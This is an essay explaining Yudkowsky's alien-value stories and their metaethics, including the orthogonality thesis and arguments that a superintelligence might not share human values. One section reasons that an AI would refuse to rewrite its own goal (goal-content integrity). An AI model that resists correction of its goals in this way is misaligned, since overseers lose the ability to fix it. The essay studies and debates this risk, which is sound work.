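# Alien-value stories in rationalist metaethics: the Pebblesorters, the Babyeaters and the Superhappies

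## Where do these alien stories come from, and what do you need to know to read them?

"Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" (2008) and "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) are works of philosophical fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. The first is a four-minute parable about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The second is a novella in which a human starship meets the Babyeaters, who eat their own children as a moral duty, and the Superhappies, who have abolished their own suffering and want to abolish everyone else's. Yudkowsky invented all three species largely to explain a theory about what moral words mean.

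### How Yudkowsky came to write them

Both stories first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others. He posted the parable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, on 10 August 2008, towards the end of a long series on the nature of morality. (An index on the website LessWrong, *Metaethics Sequence*, dates the series mainly from 20 June to 22 August.) Yudkowsky had explained his theory at length on 29 July in *The Meaning of Right*. The philosopher Toby Ord then gave an incorrect one-line summary of it, that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a professional philosopher had missed the point, the explanation needed redoing. He redid it on 8 August in *Morality as Fixed Computation* and again on 9 August. The parable, posted the next day, does not state the theory.

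His reason for caring was partly practical. In *The Meaning of Right* he describes himself as a programmer of "Friendly AI" who has to make a physical system outside himself do what is right, and so needs to know what "right" means. The Pebblesorters, too, are about to build thinking machines. Yudkowsky sets the novella, by contrast, in a future where AI never worked, so the people on the ship must make the decisions.

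*Three Worlds Collide* was published in eight daily parts from 30 January 2009, with two alternative endings and an epilogue. In his introduction, Yudkowsky says he wrote the novella "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", along with other matters of rational conduct, and that it then grew. While it was still running, the science fiction writer Peter Watts urged his readers to catch up in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, telling them that the action so far consisted of people round a conference table tearing out their hair. He compared it to a first-contact story Jonathan Swift might have written if he had known game theory. (Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food.) Watts's description fits the genre fairly well, since the starships are there to bring the parties together to negotiate.

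Yudkowsky's posts later moved to LessWrong, the community site he founded in 2009. Much of the debate about the stories has taken place there, among people who call themselves rationalists and share his interest in probability, decision-making and AI. A reader named Kaj commented on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* on LessWrong to ask permission to translate the parable for a Finnish book on developing technologies, and the translation was later published. The video channel Rational Animations later made a film that narrates the story word for word.

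### What metaethics asks

Ordinary ethics is about whether to accept a sentence like "eating children is wrong", and about the hard cases near it. Metaethics is about what kind of claim a person makes by saying it, whether or not we accept it. Does the sentence describe something, and if so, what? Could everyone believe the opposite and be mistaken? How would anyone find out? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* entry includes among its typical questions whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, and where moral facts come from if there are any.

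A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. The usual term for such truths is "stance independent", which the opening post of *Debate morality is objective* on the Effective Altruism Forum also uses. The fact that a certain person has arms is stance independent. If "eating children is wrong" is true in the same way, a whole planet of contented child-eaters could be wrong even if nobody ever objected.

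Moral relativism is the view that the sentence is true or false only relative to a culture, species or standard. By our standard it comes out true. By the Babyeaters' it comes out false, and there is no further standard, standing above both, that could settle the matter. (A relativist can still allow for error. A Babyeater who misapplies the Babyeater standard has made a mistake by that standard.)

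Expressivists think moral sentences express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts. On this view, someone who calls eating children wrong is opposing it, and perhaps planning to stop it. A human and a Babyeater would then clash roughly as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut, though expressivists have worked hard to explain why moral disputes feel weightier.

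Moral realism comes in stronger and weaker forms, and the difference matters when reading stories about aliens. A LessWrong post, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, describes a very strong form, on which all or almost all beings, human, alien or artificial, would agree on how the universe ought to be if they had enough computing power and scientific knowledge, and would help to bring it about. Few academic realists claim anything like this. The post opens with a remark by Ord, who cites a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. The post argues that most of those realists mean something far weaker. An alien that knew all the science and still ate its children would be a counterexample to the strong form, if such an alien is possible, but a more typical realist could say that the alien is wrong.

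In the comments under that post, Yudkowsky complains that "realism" covers two different ideas. One is that moral statements answer a well-formed question and so are true or false. The other is that some transcendent stuff compels every agent to obey it, and could make murder right by being in a different state. He accepts the first idea, rejects the second, and prefers to call himself a moral cognitivist. He also denies being a relativist, which several commenters found hard to believe.

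Yudkowsky calls an account of morality "naturalistic" if it uses only what the rest of science and mathematics uses. He holds that only physical events, logical implications, or mixtures of the two can make a statement true. He writes in *The Meaning of Right* that there are no little value tags hanging off electrons, and asks why anyone should pay attention to what was written on them if there were.

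Readers also need the term "terminal value", which means something valued for itself and not as a means to something else. Most people can easily say why eating children is wrong: it kills them, and painfully. If asked why that is bad, most soon have no further reason to give but are still sure that it is, because they have reached a terminal value. Yudkowsky's standard example is a child on a railway track. Pressing a button pulls a string, the string flips a switch, and the switch stops the train. The button, the string and the switch matter only because the child will live. Someone might add that the child could grow up to be a great scientist or a useful trading partner, but then we can ask why that matters. A means can also become a terminal value over time. The Babyeaters' ancestors culled their young because there was too little food. Their descendants acquired the technology to do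 without the cull but kept it as the central truth of life.

Yudkowsky wrote the stories to illustrate his own metaethics, the fixed-computation view. On this view, "right" refers to one particular standard, the one human moral judgement tracks, whatever other beings care about. Nobody can write the standard out in full. It is something like an enormous question (did anyone die, are people happy, do they control their own lives, and so on), and it includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Yudkowsky writes that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might well kill them, but killing would not have become right. He compares human beings to a calculator that computes 2 + 3, as opposed to one that computes what it will itself display, for which any answer would be correct.

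### Why invent aliens?

Human moral disagreements are poor evidence about the nature of morality because the two sides usually differ about the facts too, or one has something to gain, or neither has thought about the question for very long. Yudkowsky doubts that any present dispute between neurologically normal people is impossible to settle, since they share one evolved psychology. So it is hard to confidently identify a human dispute in which the reasoning is finished and only a difference in values remains.

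An author can invent an alien that is highly intelligent but doesn't share human values. The Babyeaters, for example, have the scientific method, a theory of probability and faster-than-light travel, but they want different things from us. Such aliens are useful because every intelligent creature we have met also has recognisably human concerns, which makes it easy to assume that greater intelligence would bring more of those concerns. Yudkowsky makes the same point without fiction in *The Meaning of Right*, where he argues that the space of possible minds is too large for any moral argument to persuade all of them. His example is a mind that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. A moral argument would not move it, however intelligent it was.

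A human psychopath would be a less useful example because readers see a psychopath as a person with something missing, and the fault then seems to lie in what is missing. The Babyeaters have honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe, and they love the children they eat. Before Yudkowsky, the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had imagined a twin of Earth whose people use our moral words for different properties.

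Stipulating an alien that reasons faultlessly and eats children does not show that such a creature could exist, though. The reader assumes that it could. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called a thought experiment built to produce a particular judgement in its reader an "intuition pump". According to the New Statesman (2024), he coined the phrase in response to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself behind a door, manipulating Chinese symbols by rule so successfully that the people on the other side believe he understands Chinese. He plainly doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer, which works in much the same way, doesn't either. Dennett worried that the picture was persuading people where an argument should have. He later used the phrase for thought experiments he admired as well. Readers can test an intuition pump by changing the details that produce the judgement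 and seeing whether the judgement survives.

With both stories, it helps to ask how changing a detail would change your reaction. In "Three Worlds Collide", the Babyeater children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest as the adults eat them. Yudkowsky could have made them mindless larvae without changing the aliens' history or moral vocabulary, and I suspect few readers would then have felt much.

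Pebbles are so remote from anything people care about that devotion to them looks comic, even when it leads to nuclear war. The Babyeaters' values seem monstrous and the Pebblesorters' seem silly, and much of that difference comes from the use of babies in one story and pebbles in the other.

The stories raise two questions that readers easily confuse. The first is about value contingency, the claim that a species' values could have been different had its history been different. This is a question about causes, and evolutionary biology bears on it. Yudkowsky gives the Babyeaters a detailed origin in early farming and scarce food, but for the Pebblesorters he offers only guesses, including runaway sexual selection. The second question is about moral reference, or what a moral word such as "good" refers to and what makes it refer to that. This is a question about meaning, and a complete history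 of the species that uses the word might not answer it.

An example from *The Meaning of Right* helps to distinguish them. It describes imaginary creatures whose brains automatically tag any group of objects with the remainder left when you divide their number by five. The creatures know no arithmetic. To them, a group of 17 has a certain look, which a group of 2 shares, and they have a word for it. They notice remainders because of an accident of their past, but 17 would still leave a remainder of 2 if they had evolved differently or had never existed.

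So someone can accept that human values are entirely contingent and still have to decide what "good" means. The word may work like the creatures' word for a remainder. In that case, if our ancestors had lived as the Babyeaters' ancestors did, we would have grown up caring about something other than goodness. Or "good" may mean whatever the speaker's species values, in which case eating children would have been good. Both answers assume the same history, so learning more about that history will not, by itself, decide between them.

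## What happens in the pebble-sorting story, and what is it meant to show?

### The story

The Pebblesorters build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, and their philosophers hold that this is the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy. But no Pebblesorter can say what makes a heap correct, so they sometimes disagree about particular heaps.

At the start of the history in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, the Pebblesorters build mostly small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles, because they can't tell whether larger ones are correct. Then, three thousand years before the story's present, the Great Leader Biko makes a heap of 91 and proclaims it correct, and his admirers build many more. Over the next few centuries, as the admirers' power fades, the best-educated Pebblesorters begin to feel that 91 is incorrect. Eventually they are sure, and they scatter every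 heap of 91, with some regret because a few were great works of art. They even scatter Biko's original, which was made of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour. No later civilisation seriously defends 91.

As the heaps grow, countries go to war over them. The Great War of 1957 takes its name from the size of the disputed heap, not from a year. Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei fight it, with the first nuclear weapons used on the planet, until a philosopher from Y'not'ha-nthlei called At'gra'len'ley puts a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. This is so persuasive that even Y'ha-nthlei reluctantly agrees to stop building heaps of 1957, at least for the time being. (In the blog version of *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* it is Y'not'ha-nthlei that gives way, so the philosopher talks round the home side.)

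After the war, governments avoid taking a public position on large heaps. Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, go further and deny that pebble-sorting has ever progressed. They say that opinion has wandered at random, and that it looks like progress only because each age condemns the ages that differed from it. Heaps of 91 were once in fashion, and later it became fashionable to condemn them. If someone protests "But… 13!", the Relativists reply that treating this as a good argument is just another convention. Most Pebblesorters consider this a philosophy of despair.

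The Pebblesorters may soon build artificial intelligences that can improve themselves, and the Relativists warn against it. A machine that isn't a Pebblesorter might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. The Relativists think it would be no more wrong than anyone else, but Pebblesorters don't want heaps of 8, so they say the Pebblesorters should strap bombs to the computers and force the machine to build heaps of 7. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd. They think a superintelligence would easily see which heaps were correct. Even if Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they say, it would have become smart enough to notice the error and change its own goal to heaps of 101 or 103. They also think a mind that built heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be a threat. So they keep combining algorithms at random on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges.

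They also take comfort from other animals. Their closest evolutionary relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only 2 or 3 pebbles, and occasionally a stupid heap of 9. Fish make no heaps at all. The parable ends with the Pebblesorters' conclusion: "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps. Why would that trend break?"

### The rule they can't see

A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The parable never mentions primes, but the approved heaps (2, 3, 7, 23, 29, 101, 103) are all prime, while the rejected heaps of 8 (2 × 4), 9 (3 × 3) and 91 (7 × 13) are not. Readers can easily mistake 91 for a prime because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One reader admitted in the comments to not having noticed the primes until someone else mentioned them. Much like the Pebblesorters, that reader had followed all the verdicts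 without seeing what they had in common.

At'gra'len'ley's display works because 19 × 103 = 1957. Anyone can lay out 1957 pebbles as a rectangle, in 19 rows of 103, whereas a prime number of pebbles can only form a single line. The two heaps therefore amount to a proof that 1957 is incorrect, which a single multiplication confirms and no later discovery could overturn. "But… 13!" is the same argument against 91 with the other factor, 7, left out, so the Relativists are dismissing half of a proof as a convention.

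No such simple display would prove a large heap correct. Because 1951 is prime, there is no pair of smaller heaps to exhibit. The obvious proof is to divide 1951 by each of the fourteen primes from 2 to 43 and find a remainder every time. (It is safe to stop at 43 because if 1951 did split into two factors, at least one would be no bigger than its square root, which is about 44.2.) Bigger heaps require more divisors, so it makes sense that the Pebblesorters firmly reject 91 and 1957 but remain nervous about large heaps in general.

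Biko made a real mistake, because the rule holds whether or not anyone has stated it. Even if he had persuaded every Pebblesorter alive, 91 would still have been 7 × 13. His descendants made real progress when they scattered his heaps, because they were correcting that mistake. The war also ended through rational argument, because the two small heaps were directly relevant to the two countries' disagreement, though neither country could have explained how.

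One commenter found it strange that the display could convince Pebblesorters who didn't understand the multiplication behind it. But people do something similar with language. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big house" is wrong, and a well-chosen parallel may change their minds about a doubtful sentence, even if they couldn't state a rule about the order of adjectives. *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* reproduces the LessWrong wiki's one-line summary, which describes the Pebblesorters as a society that doesn't understand what its values actually are. If they had known the rule, they could have settled the question of 1957 quickly.

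Commenters disagreed about how the Pebblesorters would take the news. One guessed that many of them would feel their civilisation had lost its basis. Another thought they would be thrilled, since they could now calculate the answers and stop fighting. The text supports the second view, because Pebblesorters say they live to build correct heaps, and working out which heaps are correct is only a means to that.

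Other readers complained that a species with computers would surely have discovered prime numbers already. It would, but if the rule were hard enough to have escaped such a species, no reader would spot it either. (Whether human values have any comparably simple rule beneath them is a separate question.)

### What each side gets wrong

A commenter called Yvain drew two lessons from the parable. The first is that questions within a moral system have real answers. Calling 1957 an incorrect heap is no more arbitrary than saying that 1957 isn't prime. The second is that arithmetic gives no reason to spend your life building prime heaps rather than, say, even ones, so a visitor could learn everything about primes and still not sort any pebbles.

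Yvain thought the same of us and called humanity's choice of moral system "relative, arbitrary, and meaningless". Someone objected that morality can't be arbitrary when nearly everything it condemns is harmful to others. The reply was that "avoid harm" looks sensible to us because we already care about harm. A mind that didn't would have no more reason to follow that rule than to follow "make paperclips". The writer added that they would still much rather live in a free and prosperous utopia than be paperclips.

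In the parable, each side accepts one of these lessons and wrongly takes it to rule out the other. Most Pebblesorters correctly believe that 91 is an incorrect heap and that they have learned something since Biko's day. They then assume that any sufficiently clever mind would want to act on what they have learned. The Relativists see that a machine might not share the Pebblesorters' concerns, but they also deny that anything makes 91 incorrect, and their evidence is that Pebblesorters still disagree about large heaps. That is weak evidence, since people who can't state the rule will naturally disagree about numbers that are hard to factor. Nor would a machine that built heaps of 8 have shown that 8 is prime. (What the word "correct" would refer to in such a machine's mouth is a further question.)

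The Relativists still give the safer advice about AI, even though they are wrong about heaps.

### Why the trend might break

The Pebblesorters have good evidence that smarter Pebblesorters make better heaps. But Pebblesorters were already trying to build correct heaps, and anyone who wants something will usually get better at it by becoming more intelligent. Pebpanzees are close relatives and presumably have the same urge in a weaker form. The evidence therefore doesn't show that all intelligent minds would want to build correct heaps, just as a survey finding that the cleverest chess players win the most games wouldn't show that all clever people want to play chess.

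Fish are unintelligent and have no interest in heaps. Either fact would explain why they never build any, so fish are not evidence that the trend extends to other kinds of animal. To find out which fact matters, the Pebblesorters would need to examine a highly intelligent creature that had never cared about heaps. Humans are an example, but the Pebblesorters have never met such a creature.

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible mind. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal,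 and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky gives a simple argument for the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. If ordinary intelligence is enough to pursue paperclips for money, it should also be enough for a mind that wants them for their own sake.

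Bostrom argues that a moral realist can accept the thesis, even though a superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts and might be expected to act on them. His first answer comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, a machine could learn that a heap is incorrect, or that an act is wrong, and be unmoved. Bostrom's second answer doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but he points out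 that the man might still be excellent at planning.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend. If a Pebblesorter insisted that a truly intelligent mind must also appreciate correct heaps, the Pebblesorters would have no reason to expect that kind of intelligence to emerge from algorithms thrown together at random. A machine with only the narrow kind could still do a great deal of damage.

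Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis says only that the space of possible designs includes AIs that make paperclips, as well as nice ones. It doesn't predict which of them anyone will build. It contradicts the view that an AI built to make paperclips would inevitably reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and start to value all sapient life. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people defend this modest claim and then slide into a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The parable doesn't support the stronger claim, because it shows only that the Pebblesorters have no guarantee that an intelligent AI would share their values.

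The Pebblesorters' prediction about Biko's machine is very close to the view that Arbital rejects, and simple arithmetic shows why it is wrong. Suppose the machine has 9,100 pebbles. If it keeps its goal, it can build 100 heaps of 91. If it rewrites its goal to favour 101, it will build 90 heaps of 101 and none of 91. It has to judge these options by its current goal, which counts only heaps of 91, so the choice is between 100 and zero. It will therefore leave its goal alone, however clever it becomes. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks that most goals would give an agent a reason for it. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it, or one that already wants to become more compassionate. Neither applies to a machine whose only goal is to build heaps of 91.

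In the story, Biko's machine has the number 91 itself written into its goal. The prediction would be more reasonable if Biko had told the machine to build *correct* heaps and believed that 91 was one, because finding out that 91 = 7 × 13 could then give the machine a reason to stop.

### Knowing the rule and caring about it

An early commenter argued that a superintelligence would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they had never seen it themselves. As long as they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. The commenter concluded that anyone who builds an AI that can communicate with humans will give it a similar morality "without even trying".

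The objector is surely right about the primes, since a machine that could study a few hundred of the Pebblesorters' verdicts would soon find the pattern. Other commenters didn't dispute this. One pointed out that the objector could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he would now dedicate his life to prime-numbered heaps. Another wrote that nobody doubts a superintelligent AI would know what we want, and that "the problem is that it might not care."

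The objection depends on the words "as long as they programmed". Getting a machine to care about correct heaps is the difficult part, and the Pebblesorters haven't attempted it. Yvain considered what would happen if they built an AI and told it only to do whatever seemed right to it. If that were enough to produce prime-numbered heaps, an AI built by humans and given the same instruction should start piling up pebbles too. Yvain thought the Pebblesorters' machine would more likely do nothing or fail spectacularly.

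The objector also has an advantage over the Pebblesorters because he knows the rule. He can argue that primes are a basic part of mathematics and that any powerful mind would notice them. A Pebblesorter can say only that correctness is obvious, so a clever machine couldn't miss it. That is a much worse argument, and it is the one we have if we can't state the rule behind our own values.

Even a machine that knew the rule and cared about it might have trouble convincing the Pebblesorters. One commenter imagined it telling them to build a heap of 108,301 pebbles, a prime number. Their legislatures then spend ten years debating whether to believe the machine, and someone complains that the number is nothing like 2029.

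### The birds of 2025

Yudkowsky retold the parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The *Resources for Chapter 5* page on the book's website leaves several questions to the printed chapter, including whether sufficiently intelligent AIs will discover that the right thing to do is to help us all flourish, as the Pebblesorters would have expected.

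The chapter opens with the Correct-Nest aliens, whom *IABIED Book Review* describes as an intelligent bird species that prizes having a prime number of stones in its nests. The 2008 parable only guessed at where the passion for heaps came from, but the birds evolved to find certain numbers of stones correct. This origin is somewhat easier to believe, since real birds fuss over their nests. Later in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to pebbles, remarking that we wouldn't spend the universe's resources on making sure all our houses contained a large prime number of them.

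Another page of the website, *Orthogonality*, continues the conversation between two of the birds. The boy-bird suspects that if aliens don't care about stones, the birds' own standards must be arbitrary. The girl-bird replies that birds are born asking a question, and that "thirteen is correct and nine is incorrect" is a true answer to it. Aliens who pursue other things aren't giving a different answer, because they aren't asking that question. She compares this to humour, saying that meeting aliens who never laughed wouldn't prove that no jokes were funny. The aliens might even learn to calculate which jokes we would laugh at, but they wouldn't enjoy them.

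In the 2008 story, no character holds this position. Only the Relativists expect a machine to have different goals, and they also believe that nothing makes 91 incorrect. The reader has to work out that the Relativists are right about the machine and their opponents are right about 91. The girl-bird makes both points herself, so the argument is easier to follow, but the reader has less to work out.

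The boy-bird also suggests, as no Pebblesorter did, that aliens advanced enough to travel among the stars would be rich enough to spare a tiny fraction of their wealth to put the correct number of stones in their nests. The girl-bird replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for them. She does think that love and friendship are less peculiar to birds and could arise in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about machines, which don't come from evolution. The website adds that a superintelligence might do very well in a written ethics exam and still not act on any of its answers.

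The 2008 story was meant to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee correct heaps. The biggest change in the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares make a prediction. Right after the new parable, in a passage reproduced in *IABIED misc discussion thread* on LessWrong, they write that most alien species probably wouldn't choose to fill their homes with large prime numbers of stones, because there are too many other things to want. They call this as easy to predict as a losing lottery ticket. Similarly, they say, most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

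One commenter in the thread objects that if human-friendly goals are a small target among all possible goals, that is some reason to worry that developers will miss, but it doesn't show that they will. Another adds that the lottery comparison treats every possible mind as equally likely, which is not how people build AI in reality.

The objection is a good one, because AI developers are trying to make their systems care about people, while nobody is trying to make distant aliens care about prime numbers. The book's website concedes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how easy or hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their previous chapter, where they argue that current training methods tend to produce strange preferences that nobody intended. If that argument fails, the story about the birds doesn't give another reason to expect such preferences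 in AI.

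## What happens when humans meet the baby-eating and pain-abolishing aliens?

The human crew in *Three Worlds Collide* meets two alien species that don't share its values, whereas the Pebblesorters and the stone-counting birds only imagine such minds. The crew meets both species within about a day and has to decide what to do about them. The Babyeaters have weaker technology than humanity, and the Superhappies have far stronger technology.

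### First contact

People in this future travel by starline, a kind of wormhole that opens near a star. When a starline at the colony of Huygens flares up, a research ship called the Impossible Possible World goes through to investigate. It finds the debris of a nova and an alien ship that came for the same reason. Lord Akon chairs the human ship's Command Conference and makes its decisions. The Ship's Confessor, a hooded official, guards the crew's sanity. He may stun anyone who loses their mind, but he has sworn never to lead.

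Akon has to make his first decision within minutes. Either ship could probably destroy the other by striking first, and the Lord Pilot wants to put up deflectors. Akon leaves them down, as the aliens have, because he assumes that no species could colonise space without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The Confessor tells Akon that he assumes too much. This time Akon is right, and the ships start exchanging information, which shows that they can cooperate without agreeing about anything else.

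The aliens send an enormous archive, which an old program claims to translate with 70% confidence. In the program's version of their greeting, the aliens observe that the humans have not kicked them and conclude that the humans eat babies. The crew laugh. But the translation is better than it looks. Because the aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children", the greeting amounts to "you didn't attack us, so you must be good people". (The ship's Xenopsychologist later wonders whether they also meant it literally.)

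By the next day, nobody is laughing. Akon asks for any reasonable interpretation in which the aliens do not eat their own children, and the Xenopsychologist can suggest only that the whole archive might be fiction. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the mistranslated word turns out to be "babies". The victims can talk, and "preteens" would have been closer. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives.

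### How the Babyeaters think

The Xenopsychologist traces the practice to a conflict between each parent's interest and the tribe's. The ancestral Babyeaters kept all their young in a shared pen and fed them on crystal, which they farmed. Each parent gained by adding more children, since more of its own were then likely to survive, but the tribe couldn't grow enough crystal for them all. It raised more healthy young in total if the adults thinned out the pen and gave the survivors more food and attention. A parent who hid a child, or went easy on its own children during the cull, was therefore cheating everyone else, and the tribe treated such parents as traitors. (Whether evolution could really produce such a species is a question for biologists.)

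Eating their children was the Babyeaters' first great group norm. As their societies grew more complex, evolution reused the emotions behind it for honour, friendship and concern for the good of the tribe. The Xenopsychologist calls this the emotional circuitry of infanticide. The sacrifice is holy to the Babyeaters because parents have to overcome their love for their children. Humans can recognise the pattern, since we also admire people who put duty above family.

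The Babyeaters write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. They have no concept of forgiveness. They think anyone who spares a wrongdoer must want to keep an ally or gain a puppet, or must be lazy or cowardly. They also punish those who fail to punish.

The Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, asks whether the humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Confessor replies gently, "I don't believe that's how it works." His answer expresses the main metaethical point of the first part. The Babyeaters already know that the children are conscious and want to live, so the humans have no missing fact to supply. An argument would have to start from a value the Babyeaters hold that counts against the winnowing, their name for the cull. They love their children, but they have already weighed that love against the winnowing and concluded that the winnowing should take priority.

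The Xenopsychologist adds that convincing the Babyeaters that the winnowing is a terrible crime might be worse than failing to. They would still have no concept of forgiveness, and nothing could stop them from hunting themselves to extinction. Changing one value while leaving the others in place can produce a morality that nobody wanted.

The Babyeaters adopted science as a moral reform. They used to fight every war to extermination because they took a mistaken belief as proof that the believer was inherently flawed. Then they developed the idea of a reasonable mistake, one made by reasoning from too little evidence. If a large group got something wrong, it had probably made a reasonable mistake, and there was no need to kill its members. Many Babyeaters found this counterintuitive, so in their last war the users of science killed everyone else. They have had world peace ever since, though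 they still execute individual heretics.

The doctrine distinguishes people who lack evidence from people who have it and want something different. It offers humans little protection, because no further evidence would persuade them to eat their children.

Nearly all the aliens in Babyeater science fiction eat their young, and in some stories wise elders explain that no species could evolve intelligence and cooperation in any other way. The Pebblesorters reasoned similarly when they predicted that smarter minds would build smarter heaps. In a few Babyeater stories, the heroes have to exterminate monsters that don't eat their children.

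### What should the humans do?

In the second part, the crew discuss what to do about the Babyeaters and find no acceptable answer. They could wipe out the species, imprison all of its members forever on suicide watch, or leave them alone and let the children go on dying over days in their parents' stomachs.

Akon says that the humans wish to respect the Babyeaters' choices and their nature as a species, but that the children don't share the choice. The children are Babyeaters too, and they scream in protest, which complicates the simplest relativist advice, to judge Babyeaters by Babyeater standards. Rescuing the children wouldn't settle the matter, because a rescued child would grow up and want to eat its own children.

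### The Superhappies arrive

While the humans are still arguing, a third ship appears, covered in waving tentacles and so advanced that it needs no shields against the radiation. Its crew have read everything the humans sent to the Babyeaters. In their first message, they say that they love humanity, want it to be super happy, and would like to have sex.

The Superhappies' offer of sex is an ordinary greeting. In *The Super Happy People (3/8)*, the crew work out that Superhappies use a single biological system for both heredity and thought, where humans use DNA for one and neurons for the other. Superhappies share thoughts by having sex, and probably did so before they were intelligent. The accompanying feeling appears in their messages only as "untranslatable 2". When their first spokesman learns that humans don't have it, he weeps because he has found no trace of love among the stars. Akon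 protests that love is very important to humans. Both are sincere, but they mean different things by the word.

The Superhappies feel whatever they understand others to be feeling. The distress of learning about the Babyeater children incapacitates most of their crew, and command passes to three specialists called kiritsugu, who can keep functioning in an emergency. Their leader, the Lady 3rd, asks why the humans haven't disabled the Babyeater ship. Akon answers that the Babyeaters didn't disable the human ship. "You are symmetrists, then," she says, and she soon holds him to that principle.

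She tells him that her species abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict as soon as it had the technology. They have no crime or war, and they don't lie, even in jokes or fiction. She says humans also prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence, yet haven't "repaired" themselves, and she asks them to do so.

### The same complaint, twice

Akon had just wondered whether the new aliens would turn out to molest kittens. He now realises that, to the Superhappies, humans are the equivalent of kitten molesters. Almost every claim the humans make against the Babyeaters has a counterpart in the Superhappies' case against humanity.

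| Claim | Humans about Babyeaters | Superhappies about humans |
|---|---|---|
| Children suffer and beg for it to stop | They scream as adults eat them | They feel pain and call for it to end |
| Technology could have ended the suffering | Babyeaters could have limited births to one | Humans could have removed pain |
| Adults defend it with a theory | The winnowing is the central truth of life | Pain belongs to the life that humans have chosen |
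| The children don't hold the theory | They protest | They don't contemplate what pain means |
| Outsiders suffer from knowing about it | The crew weep | The Superhappy crew collapse |
| The accuser is the stronger party | The humans have the better ship | The humans have no defence |

The third part uses this symmetry to test the humans' moral confidence. If they may override the Babyeaters for the children's sake, they need to explain why the Superhappies may not override humans for the sake of human children.

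Akon argues that the Superhappies share other people's pain, so they too must believe that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. The Lady 3rd denies it. Her species has a simple, general ability to feel what others feel, and never bothered to make an exception for pain. If they met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop sharing its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead. She regards sympathetic suffering as a side effect that her species has so far tolerated, not as a terminal value.

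A commenter on *The Super Happy People (3/8)* noticed that Akon could have given the same excuse. Humans might be leaving pain in place because they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. The novella's opening supports this by describing a future in which biotechnology only "sort-of worked". But the excuse would invite the Superhappies, who are very good at biotechnology, to offer help.

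Akon then says that humans chose this life. The Lady 3rd replies that choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children haven't chosen anything. Appealing to a right to choose for oneself isn't neutral, because the two sides value that right differently.

The parallel between human parents and Babyeaters isn't perfect. Human parents don't inflict pain as a sacrament, and a grazed knee hurts far less than being digested for days. The commenter Michael Vassar added that humans can see the Superhappies' life as perhaps a better expression of human values than their own, but Babyeaters don't see human life as a better expression of theirs. Another commenter thought the two cases were more alike, since Babyeaters presumably dislike suffering too and would prevent it wherever the winnowing didn't require it.

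### An interlude about changing values

In the fourth part, Akon and the Confessor talk alone. Akon says that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness, and complains that this should have been enough. Instead, he says, it only makes them able to "be horrible by each others' standards". The three species can accuse one another of cruelty because they have so much in common, whereas a machine that wanted only paperclips would be dangerous but wouldn't accuse anyone.

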